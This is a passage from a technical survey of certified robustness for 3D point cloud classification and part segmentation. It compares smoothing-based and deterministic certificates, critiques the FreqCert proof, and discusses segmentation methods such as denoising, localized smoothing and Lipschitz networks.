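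For rotations of up to 3° on 1,024-point objects, the deterministic verifier 3DCertify certified only 37.1% of correctly classified objects, while 3DeformRS, which uses smoothing, certified 100% with the same network weights. The network evidently labels slightly rotated objects very consistently, so 3DCertify's low figure is most likely due to loose bounds. Smoothing was also much faster, taking about 40 seconds per noise level on a CPU, compared with about 89,000 seconds for 3DCertify at 10° and 64 points.

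But Pérez and colleagues tried up to 18 noise levels in this comparison and kept the largest radius for each object. Anyone deploying a model must fix the noise level in advance or prove that an attacker cannot change the choice. The 100% is therefore an upper estimate for any single smoothed model. Taking the best of 18 tests, each with a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, also raises that risk to as much as 1.8%.

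Additivity also determines whether the 3DeformRS guarantee applies directly to a deployed model. The theorem compares the vote on the clean object, deformed by random parameters, with the vote after a fixed amount δ is added to those parameters. A deployed model receives an object that the attacker has already deformed by δ, and applies its random deformation on top. The two procedures agree for rotation about one axis, shearing and translation. They differ for tapering, general linear maps and rotations about several axes, so the reported radii for these deformations do not directly protect a deployed model.

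### Points that move individually

None of the certificates in the ShapeNet table cover attacks that move points individually. A 64-point cloud has 192 coordinates, and rotating it about one axis traces a curve through the 192-dimensional space of such clouds. The certificate covers only clouds on that curve. Moving one point slightly takes the cloud off the curve, and every copy in the vote then contains the moved point, so the vote gives no guarantee against this change.

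A rotation certificate does not cover ordinary measurement error. If someone scans a chair, turns it by 30° and scans it again, the scanner measures slightly different points. The certificate for the first scan applies to a rotated copy of that scan, but not to the second scan.

Because the grid method uses noise on the coordinates, it can certify against rotation combined with limited movement of individual points. Suppose the certified ℓ2 radius around each tested rotation is 0.17 and every rotation in the range lies within 0.10 of a tested one. The certificate then still holds if an attacker rotates the object anywhere in the range and also moves individual points by a combined ℓ2 distance of up to 0.07.

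SegCertify could use this to certify part labels against rotations and moved points at once. If half of the 0.17 were reserved for moved points, covering ±10° about one axis would take about 50 tested angles for 2,048 points at 0.5 from the axis. Testing them would take about 45 minutes per object at SegCertify's reported speed. The network would also need training on rotated objects, and nobody appears to have tried this.

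The ranking of the methods changes when the attacker only moves points individually. When the attacker could shift every coordinate by 0.01, *TPC* certified 64.4% of 64-point ModelNet40 objects and 47.0% of 256-point ones, while 3DCertify, with a network trained for verification, certified 70.9% and 67.0%.

Making a network robust to rotation may make it less robust to moved points. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared ten point cloud classifiers and found that rotation hardly affected networks with built-in rotation invariance, but that these networks were measurably less robust to noise. Whether the same trade-off affects certified part labels is unknown.

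## Certificates against added and deleted points

No published certificate appears to protect part labels against points that an attacker adds or deletes. PointGuard and PointCert offer this protection for object classification by splitting a cloud into many small sub-clouds, classifying each one, and taking a vote over the results. On ModelNet40, PointGuard guarantees correct labels for about 70% of objects when an attacker may alter any 30 of 2,048 points, and PointCert guarantees them for 79% when the attacker may alter any 50 of 10,000. FreqCert also takes a vote over sub-clouds, but it claims protection against small movements of points, and its proof is invalid.

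### Why Gaussian noise cannot cover a changed number of points

The smoothing theorem requires that the clean cloud and the attacked cloud can produce some of the same noisy copies. Gaussian noise moves points but never adds or removes any, so a 2,048-point cloud and the same cloud with one extra point have no noisy copies in common. A base model could label a point "wing" in every 2,048-point cloud and "fuselage" in every 2,049-point cloud. Adding one point would then reduce the vote for "wing" from 100% to zero, whatever the noise level.

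If an attacker deletes one point and adds another, the count stays at 2,048, and the theorem treats the change as moving a single point. In a cloud of radius 1, that move can be as long as 2, well beyond the largest radius in the ShapeNet experiment (1.16).

### PointGuard: votes from random subsamples

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, replaced the Gaussian noise with random sampling. They draw k of the cloud's n points at random, have an ordinary classifier label this small cloud, and repeat. The most frequent label wins. If an attacker alters r points, the share of subsamples that contain none of them is

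$$\binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For n = 2,048, k = 16 and r = 30, this is 79%, so the attacker can influence only 21% of the votes.

The harm those votes can do depends on the attack. Deleting 30 points removes the 21% of subsamples that contained any of them. In the worst case, all of these had voted for the winning label, which still wins if it led the runner-up by more than 21 percentage points. Modifying 30 points can reduce the lead by twice as much, because the affected subsamples remain in the vote and may all switch to the runner-up. Adding 30 points removes no subsamples but creates new ones, equal to 26% of the original number, which may all vote for the runner-up.

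| Attack | Lead needed to certify 30 points | Most points certifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 21 percentage points | about 630 |
| Addition | 26 percentage points | 90 |
| Modification | 42 percentage points | 86 |

These values come from the formulas of Liu and colleagues. The last column assumes 10,000 subsamples, the number they used, and that every subsample gives the same label. They prove that nobody can certify more points from the same vote without knowing more about the classifier.

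Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on ModelNet40 with a PointNet trained on 16-point subsamples. It certified the correct label for 69.7% of all test objects against 30 modified points, while an attack of that size reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. It certified 73.4% of objects against 50 deleted points, 64.3% against 100 and 53.5% against 150. Certifying a label against 150 deleted points requires a lead of about 71 percentage points, so more than half of the objects can nearly always be recognised from 16 random points.

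The defence DUP-Net kept 57.7% accuracy when a particular attack deleted 150 points. Liu and colleagues point out that their guaranteed accuracy is only about four percentage points lower and holds against every attack that deletes 150 points.

*RS-Del* (2023) also uses random deletion to certify sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits, and *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the proof to deletion rates that vary with the input. As in PointGuard, each certificate covers one label for the whole input.

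### PointCert: one vote per group

PointGuard estimates the vote from random draws, so its guarantee is probabilistic. PointCert, by Zhang and colleagues, uses no random draws. It writes each point's coordinates as text, applies a hash function (a fixed rule that turns text into a number that looks random), and uses that number to assign the point to one of m groups. A classifier labels each group that contains any points, and PointCert outputs the most frequent label.

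Each point's group depends only on that point's coordinates, so adding or deleting other points can't change it. If the method assigned groups by row number instead, inserting a row at the top could move every point to another group.

Suppose seven of ten groups vote chair, two vote sofa and one votes bench. An added point enters one group and can change its vote from chair to sofa, which reduces chair's lead from five votes to three. A second added point can reduce the lead to one, and a third could put sofa ahead by five votes to four, so the certificate covers two added points. Deleted points have the same effect. A modified point leaves one group and enters another, so it can change two votes and reduce the lead by four. The certificate therefore covers only one modified point.

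In general, let $M_y$ be the votes for the winner and $M_l$ the votes for another label l. The certified number of points is

$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_y - \max_{l \ne y}\big(M_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l]\big)}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

Here τ is the number of groups that one altered point can affect, not SegCertify's threshold. It is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for modified points or any mixture of the three. The term 𝟙[y > l] is 1 if label l would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues prove that t is the largest number that holds for every classifier.

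PointCert divided ModelNet40 objects of 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 points each. It certified the correct label for 79% of test objects against any mixture of 50 added, deleted or modified points. This guarantee requires the correct label to lead by 200 votes, such as 300 to 100. The classifier performed best when trained on groups of this kind, and labelling one object took at most about half a second.

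In the same comparison, PointGuard certified no objects, and it could not have certified any at the settings used. Zhang and colleagues set the subsample size, k, to 256 to give both methods similar accuracy on clean objects. With 50 of 10,000 points modified, 73% of subsamples of that size contain at least one modified point, and no certificate is possible above 50%. This limits PointGuard to certifying against at most 26 modified points, whatever the classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that much smaller subsamples tolerated more modified points but lowered accuracy on clean objects.

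Both methods count altered points, regardless of how far each point moves. If measurement error shifts all 10,000 points by a micrometre, every point counts as modified, and most land in a new group. The certificates therefore complement SegCertify's ℓ2 radius, which covers tiny movements of every point.

Rescaling the cloud after the attack can invalidate these certificates, as it can SegCertify's radius. One added point far from the object shrinks the coordinates of all the others, so PointCert assigns them new hashes, and PointGuard draws every subsample from altered points. A certifier could avoid this by taking the scale from a trusted source or by rescaling each group or subsample separately.

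### What blocks the step to part labels

Neither paper certifies part labels, and the main obstacles to doing so come from how the votes work. PointCert places each point in exactly one group, so only that group can vote on the point's label. An attacker who adds one point to the group may change its vote, so the label can't be certified against even one added point. The groups are also too small, since splitting a 2,048-point ShapeNet cloud into 400 groups leaves about five points in each, which is rarely enough to show where an airplane's wing ends.

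Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, faced the same problem in certifying labels for the nodes of a graph. Splitting the nodes into separate groups leaves each node with only one vote, which guarantees nothing. They instead keep every node in every subgraph but, in each one, let only one group of nodes send information to the others. An added node can then influence other nodes in only one subgraph, yet each node still receives a vote from every subgraph. This certified about 70% of graph node labels against 200 altered nodes and edges.

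PointNet could use the same idea with a small change. The certifier could compute one global feature per group, instead of one for the whole cloud, and use each in turn to label all 2,048 points. Every point would get one vote per group, and an added point could change only the votes from its own group. The alignment networks would also have to take input from only one group at a time.

With 40 groups of about 51 points each, if 32 groups labelled a point wing and eight labelled it fuselage, wing would lead by 24 votes. The point's label would be safe against 12 added or deleted points, or six modified ones. The guarantee would be deterministic, so it would hold for all certified points at once. Nobody appears to have tested this design, and its accuracy would depend on how well 51 points represent the whole object.

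A useful baseline would be a network that labels each point using only that point's position and the object's category. If the scale is fixed, adding or deleting points could not change the labels of the others. ShapeNet objects share a standard orientation, so this network might be right fairly often. To improve on it, a voting method would have to certify more points than the network labels correctly.

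PointGuard's random subsamples could also work if each point's label came from a vote among only the subsamples that contain it. The original proof then applies to the other points in the subsample. To certify against 30 modified points in a cloud of 2,048, a subsample could contain at most 47 points, because with larger subsamples the attacker could affect more than half of the votes. With 16 points per subsample, the correct label would need about 70% of the votes. Collecting 1,000 votes for every point would take about 128,000 runs of a small network, since each run labels only 16 points.

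A second problem is that added points have no correct label, so a guarantee can cover only the original points that the attacker leaves in place, just as Li and Wang's covers only nodes of the original graph. But the user can't tell which points are original. An attacker could add 30 points in mid-air beside a mug, and the network could label them all "handle". A robot could then reach for a handle that does not exist, even if the label of every remaining original point were correct and certified. A segmentation certificate would therefore need to come with a limit on where false points can appear, or a way to reject them.

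PointNet's global feature makes part labels harder to certify, because a single added point can change it and so affect every label on the object. By contrast, *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024), which considers the labels of many nodes together, notes that a typical graph network labels each node using only nodes a few links away. A certificate for part labels can't rely on distant points being unaffected unless the network limits how far information travels.

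As of December 2026, published work has not closed this gap. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, from October 2026, tests LiDAR segmentation with attacks rather than proofs. Even for images, where the number of pixels is fixed, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* says there are few efficient certification procedures.

### FreqCert: slices chosen by graph frequency

Zhou and colleagues claim that their classification method, FreqCert, achieves a certified ℓ2 radius of up to about 0.12 on ModelNet40. They posted the paper in November 2025, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, then computes the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every point. These numbers vary slowly across the object in low-frequency eigenvectors and sharply between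 neighbours in high-frequency ones.

For each point, FreqCert finds which of the first K = 128 eigenvectors has the largest squared value at that point. The index of this eigenvector is the point's dominant frequency. The method divides the 128 frequencies into 32 bands and draws a slice of 128 points for each band, favouring points whose dominant frequency is near the band's centre. A classifier labels each slice, and a majority vote over these labels gives the final prediction.

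The certified radius in the paper is

$$R^* = \frac{\sqrt{K}\,\Delta\lambda}{8}\,\sqrt{g_{(1)}^2 + g_{(2)}^2 + \cdots + g_{(p+1)}^2}$$

Here $g_{(i)}$ is the i-th smallest distance from a point's dominant frequency to a band centre, Δλ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues of the Laplacian at index K, and p is the number of points that can change frequency before the vote is at risk. Zhou and colleagues argue that a point keeps its dominant frequency unless it moves by at least $g_i\,\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt{K})$, so an attacker must make p + 1 such moves to change the result.

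Up to 15 of the 32 slices can change, and p is 15 divided by the largest number of slices that share a point, rounded down. With 1,024 points per object, the average point appears in four slices, so the divisor is at least four and p is at most 3.

### Gaps in the FreqCert proof

The proof does not account for changes in the neighbour graph. It holds the eigenvectors fixed while the points move, but FreqCert computes the eigenvectors from the points' positions. According to the printed algorithm, a point's dominant frequency depends only on the eigenvectors, so the proof leaves out the only way an attack can change slice assignments.

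A valid proof would have to bound how much the Laplacian changes, including when two points swap places in a neighbour list. It would also need gaps between all the eigenvalues involved, since a gap at index K alone doesn't stop the first 128 eigenvectors from mixing with one another.

Even with a fixed graph, a point may have almost equal values in eigenvectors 3 and 90. A tiny change could then switch its dominant frequency, no matter how far that frequency is from a band centre. Zhou and colleagues assert a minimum difference, based on $g_i$, between the largest and second-largest values, but their argument doesn't rule out a near tie.

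The theorem also does not account for random sampling. It treats the slices as fixed and has no error probability, although two runs on the same clean object can draw different slices. Fixing the random seed would not be enough, because FreqCert scales the sampling weights in each band to sum to 1 over all points. A change in one point's frequency therefore alters every other point's chance of selection and could change the draw in any slice.

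The formula also doesn't account for how close the vote was. Allowing 15 of 32 slices to change is safe if all 32 votes were the same on the clean object, but if the vote was 18 to 14, three changed slices can reverse it. PointCert's formula accounts for this by starting from the actual lead. The classifier can also change its vote when points move within an unchanged slice (see the ShapeNet discussion).

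The proof also has algebra errors. One step requires 2x + x² to be smaller than x/2, which is false for every positive x. In another, √K wrongly moves from the denominator to the numerator between two lines. Correcting this second error alone makes the radius K/2 = 64 times smaller, reducing it from 0.12 to about 0.002.

The printed definition of $g_i$ has another problem because it includes the centre of the point's own band. Every fourth frequency lies exactly on a centre, at a distance of zero, so nearly every object would have a radius of zero. Zhou and colleagues presumably excluded the point's own band in their experiments, as their text suggests.

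FreqCert may still be a useful defence without a proof, but the attacks in its paper were probably too weak to show what it or DUP-Net, an earlier defence, can withstand. FreqCert kept over 70% accuracy under a gradient attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. DUP-Net kept 74.8% with PointNet in a similar test at 1.25, even though Sun and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to zero with an attack adapted to it.

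### The claims about smoothing

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why randomized smoothing should fail on point clouds. The first is that smoothing needs inputs of fixed size. That matters for added and deleted points, but the ℓ2 attacks in their threat model never change the number of points. The second is that small movements can change a point's neighbours or the result of preprocessing. The theorem allows for this, because everything done after the noise is added counts as part of the base model, which can be arbitrarily erratic. Only preprocessing between the attack and the noise, such as rescaling, can weaken the guarantee.

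Their experiment is equally weak evidence. If smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified nothing beyond a radius of 0.02, as they report, then no object's winning label had a certified vote share above 51.6%. But Liu and colleagues smoothed with the same σ on ModelNet40 in 2021, and their accuracy without an attack was similar to PointGuard's, which was at least 73.4%. A classifier could hardly be that accurate if it won every vote so narrowly. The failure could come from a lack of noise training or from using far too few noisy copies.

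Others besides Fischer and colleagues had certified point clouds against ℓ2 perturbations before FreqCert. In 2021, the smoothing baseline of Liu and colleagues had a certified ℓ2 radius, which they converted into a number of points. In 2022, *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* stated the ℓ2 theorem for any classifier of N points and noted that earlier work had used Gaussian smoothing on such data.

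## Methods from image segmentation that could raise certified accuracy

Researchers have made segmentation certificates stronger, more informative or much faster to compute on images and graphs. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on part labels, so the gains reported here come from other data, and the predictions for ShapeNet are inferences. Coarser labels and collective certificates look the most promising, because they don't require every point near a seam to keep its exact label.

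### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

SegCertify abstains when the votes for a label are split. Anani and colleagues noticed that the split is often between related classes. If a pixel's label fluctuates between car and truck, their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, can still certify it as a vehicle. The user supplies a tree that groups the classes into broader ones, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

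1. Run the network on n₀ noisy copies and average the class probabilities at each pixel.
2. Subtract the second-highest average from the highest. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level of the tree assigned to the pixel.
3. Draw n new noisy copies and replace each predicted label with its ancestor at the assigned level.
4. Test the votes and correct for multiple tests as in SegCertify, with the same radius.

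Grouping labels adds their votes together, so with the same noisy copies AdaptiveCertify never abstains more often than SegCertify. But a model could avoid all abstentions by labelling everything "object". Anani and colleagues therefore give a correctly certified pixel a score of

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where G is the number of original classes its label covers and |𝒴| is the total number of classes. An exact label scores 1, and a label that covers every class scores 0.

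The measured gains are modest. At R = 0.41, abstentions fell from 12% to 9% on Cityscapes street scenes, and the average score rose from 0.86 to 0.87. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, abstentions fell from 31% to 25% and the score rose from 0.53 to 0.56.

ShapeNet chairs have four parts: back, seat, legs and arms. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies give a point near the top of a leg 560 votes for seat, 400 for leg and 40 for back. SegCertify needs about 800 votes at τ = 0.75, so it abstains. Together, seat and leg have 960 votes, enough to certify "seat or leg" at the same radius. This label scores 0.5 if |𝒴| is 4. Using all 50 ShapeNet labels would give 0.82, which is too high because the object is already known to be a chair.

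Coarser labels also avoid the limit that order-independence places on exact labels. If a seat point and a leg point swap places, an order-independent model swaps their exact labels, but both points keep the coarser label "seat or leg".

A label tree suits parts poorly because one part can touch several others. A chair's seat touches the legs, the back and often the arms, so a tree that groups seat with legs can't help with a point whose label fluctuates between seat and back. One could drop the tree and test each point's two leading labels from the first batch as a pair. The proof would still hold, because the pair is fixed before the second batch is drawn. For a mug, though, the pair "body or handle" covers every part label, so certifying it gives no information.

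Data sets with finer labels would suit the original algorithm better. *PartNet* (Mo, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) provides part hierarchies for 26,671 objects, and *PartNeXt* (2025) provides them for 23,519 objects in 50 categories. If a hierarchy divides a chair's base into legs and the bars between them, the parts it groups together are also neighbours in space.

The proof of the guarantee treats each pixel's level as fixed, but a deployed model would choose the level from the attacked input. An attacker could therefore turn "seat" into "seat or leg", or the reverse. The attacker could not produce a label that shares no part with the certified one, because two such labels can't both have more than half the votes.

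### Denoising before the base model

The smoothing theorem allows any processing after the noise has been added, so a denoiser can clean each noisy copy before the network labels it. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* uses a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from different amounts of noise. The method finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, predicts the clean image in a single pass, and gives it to a segmentation network trained only on clean images. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies the same idea to medical images.

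The table gives certified accuracy on street scenes and on the general photographs in Pascal Context. The denoiser was paired with a large vision transformer.

| R | Cityscapes: SegCertify | Cityscapes: denoiser | Pascal Context: SegCertify | Pascal Context: denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 88% | 77% | 55% | 67% |
| 0.34 | 34% | 65% | 17% | 54% |
| 0.67 | 6% | 47% | 8% | 28% |

These differences average to the 21-point improvement the paper reports, but the comparison favors the denoiser. SegCertify's network was trained only for σ = 0.25, the noise level in the first row, and it ran on full-size images. On half-scale Cityscapes images, Fischer and colleagues certified 86% at R = 0.34, compared with the denoiser's best result of 68%.

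On Pascal Context, much of the gain came from the stronger segmentation network. With an HRNet, the type of network that SegCertify used, the denoiser's best result at R = 0.17 was 56%, compared with 55% without it. At R = 0.34, the denoiser's best result was 43%, compared with 36% without it, so denoising seems to help there.

Removing the noise in many small steps worked worse than removing it all at once. The repeated steps lowered certified accuracy on Cityscapes at R = 0.17 from 77% to 70%, and in one photograph they erased a flower pot and a person reading.

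At σ = 0.25, a point cloud denoiser would have to recover the object's shape and return each point to the part it came from. The second task is impossible for many points near a seam, even if the denoiser were given the exact shape. For example, if a point on a chair's seat lay 0.1 from a flat boundary with a leg, the noise would carry it across the boundary in 34% of copies. In those copies, its position would not distinguish it from a leg point, and the other points would not help because their noise is independent. The point would keep its label in only 66% of copies, too few for a threshold of 75%.

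A denoiser could restore the local shape that PointNet++ loses under noise. In principle, a segmentation network trained on noisy objects could learn to do the same, since both receive the same noisy cloud. But a denoiser doesn't need part labels, so its training data is much easier to collect.

Researchers have used diffusion to defend point cloud classifiers, though without certificates. In *PCLD*, Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024) denoise the features after each layer as well as the input. This raised PointNet++'s accuracy from 0.1% to 68% against a gradient attack on ModelNet40 objects. Denoising only the input worked about as well. They chose the number of denoising steps separately for each attack, which a real defender could not do.

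### Consistency training

A certificate depends on how often the network's predictions agree across noisy copies of an input, but ordinary training with noise optimizes only for correct labels. Consistency training adds a penalty when the predictions differ. Fischer and colleagues tried it on Cityscapes with two noisy copies per image, computing the penalty at each pixel and averaging the results.

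| Image scale | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: consistency | mIoU: ordinary | mIoU: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Half | 88% | 89% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Quarter | 84% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.42 |

All the figures are certified at R = 0.17. On full-size images, mIoU rose while accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that the less common classes benefited most. On ShapeNet, that could mean more certified points on mug handles and fewer on mug bodies, or the reverse.

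At the flat boundary between seat and leg, SegCertify abstains on every point within R = 0.17. If training moves the network's boundary 0.05 into the leg, seat points need to be only 0.12 from the true seam to be certified, but leg points need to be 0.22 from it. This raises certified accuracy only if more seat points than leg points lie near the seam. A penalty for disagreement could therefore favour large parts at the expense of small ones.

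Consistency training could help more with points that are far from any seam between parts but whose labels fluctuate because the network handles noise badly. Nobody has measured how many of the abstentions on ShapeNet come from such points. Trying consistency training would take little compute, since an ordinary training epoch took Fischer and colleagues six minutes on one graphics card and using two copies of each object would roughly double that.

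### Collective certificates and localized smoothing

SegCertify certifies each point separately, although an attacker must use the same perturbed cloud against every point. A collective certificate uses this constraint to guarantee that at least a certain number of labels stay unchanged under any single attack, though it may not identify which ones.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) introduced collective certificates for graph networks. Each node's label depends only on nearby nodes, so an attacker has to divide the budget of changes between different parts of the graph. On Citeseer, a graph data set, accounting for this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

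*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* extends the idea to networks in which distant inputs matter less but still have some influence. To label one region of an image, it adds little noise nearby and more noise further away. If $s_{n,d}$ is the noise level on input coordinate d when the model computes label n, and $p_n$ is the probability of the winning label, the label is safe whenever

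$$\sum_d \frac{(x'_d - x_d)^2}{s_{n,d}^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(p_n)\big)^2$$

Distant inputs have larger noise, so changes to them count for less. A linear program then finds how the attacker could divide its budget to break the most labels.

Suppose points A, B and C are in separate regions of an object, and each keeps its label in 75% of noisy copies when the noise is 0.25 in its own region and 1.0 in the other two. The table shows the smallest attack that the certificates can't rule out.

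| Labels broken | Noise of 0.25 everywhere | Localized noise |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Two | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Three | 0.17 | 0.28 |

With the same noise everywhere, all three labels have the same certified ball. Outside that ball, none of the three labels is guaranteed, so the collective calculation gives no improvement. With localized noise, an attacker with a budget of 0.20 can change at most one label, so at least two of the three are guaranteed to stay unchanged.

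On photographs from Pascal VOC, one localized model had certificates up to a radius of 0.45 when each pixel was considered separately, and up to 1.15 with the linear program. But the method used 15 noise patterns and needed new samples for each. Given the same total number of noisy images, SegCertify had the better trade-off between mIoU and certified radius over most of the range.

The three-point example assumes that A keeps its label despite heavy noise elsewhere. This is unlikely with PointNet, because points scattered by noise of 1.0 can easily supply the maximum values in the global feature, which affects the labels of A, B and C. An attacker could also affect all three labels with one change in that feature, without dividing the budget.

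Point clouds pose two further problems that images do not. Noise can move a point from a distant leg right beside point A. The attacker can also change which points are near A. If the model sets its noise levels from the received cloud, the attack changes those levels, but the proof requires them to stay fixed.

A 2026 method by Niazi and colleagues also varies the noise with the input and has the same issue. It uses the 500 most similar training examples to estimate how an image naturally varies, and adds noise mainly in those directions. At a nominal σ of 0.5, certified accuracy on face segmentation was 84%, compared with 27% for ordinary smoothing. The guarantee assumes that the noise stays fixed at the distribution chosen for the clean image. The certified region is long and narrow, following natural variation, instead of an ℓ2 ball, so the two percentages don't measure protection against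 the same attacks. For point clouds of chairs, such a certificate might cover longer legs but not the displacement of a single point. The certifier would also have to match points between different chairs before comparing them.

A strictly local network would make collective certification much easier. The simplest one labels each point using only its own position and the object's category. The attacker must then push points across a label boundary one at a time, and the squares of the distances add up. Suppose 655 of an object's 2,048 points, or 32%, lie within 0.17 of such a boundary, spread evenly over that distance. Starting with the closest, an attacker with a budget of 0.17 could move only about

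$$k = (3 \times 655^2)^{1/3} \approx 109$$

of them across. A collective certificate could therefore guarantee that at most 5% of labels change, while a separate certificate for each point would fail on all 655. This is a calculation for an idealised object, and such a simple network might label many points wrongly to begin with. A more useful design would give each point some information about its surroundings without letting one change affect the whole object.

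### Lipschitz networks

A network with Lipschitz constant L never changes its output by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certificate from a single run. For the ℓ2 norm, the radius is

$$R = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where F₁ and F₂ are the two highest scores. With L = 1, scores of 3.0 for seat and 2.5 for leg certify "seat" up to a radius of 0.35. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so designers usually constrain every layer to a constant of 1. The guarantee is deterministic and needs no noise.

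*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* builds a Lipschitz-constrained network for images. On Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, it certified 81.8% of pixels at R = 0.10 and 77.3% at R = 0.17. SegCertify, using a separate unconstrained network, certified 83.1% and 84.8%, respectively. The Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds per image, and SegCertify took about a minute. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on small photographs of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to do better than the Lipschitz bound.

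The same constant also gives a collective certificate. Because the bound limits the combined change in all the scores, an attacker can change a set of labels only if the squares of their individual radii sum to at most ε². If three labels each have a radius of 0.10, an attacker with ε = 0.12 can change at most one of them.

PointNet could use part of this method. Max-pooling does not increase the Lipschitz constant, because the pooled feature vector can't change by more than all the points' features combined. But the network then copies that vector to every point, so a change in it counts 2,048 times. This can raise the constant for the complete output by a factor of about 45 (√2,049), which would make the collective certificate almost useless unless the pooled vector had very little weight. For one point's scores, the factor is at most √2, so a separate certificate for each point would still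 be practical.

PointNet++ would need major changes, because a small shift in the points can change which centres and neighbours it selects. Its output can then jump, which a Lipschitz function's output can't do. Standard attention layers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out ordinary point cloud transformers.

The most likely benefit for part segmentation is speed. Small parts could still have weak guarantees. On medical images, the Lipschitz network could guarantee only that an attack of size 0.1 would hide at most 61% of a polyp's pixels.
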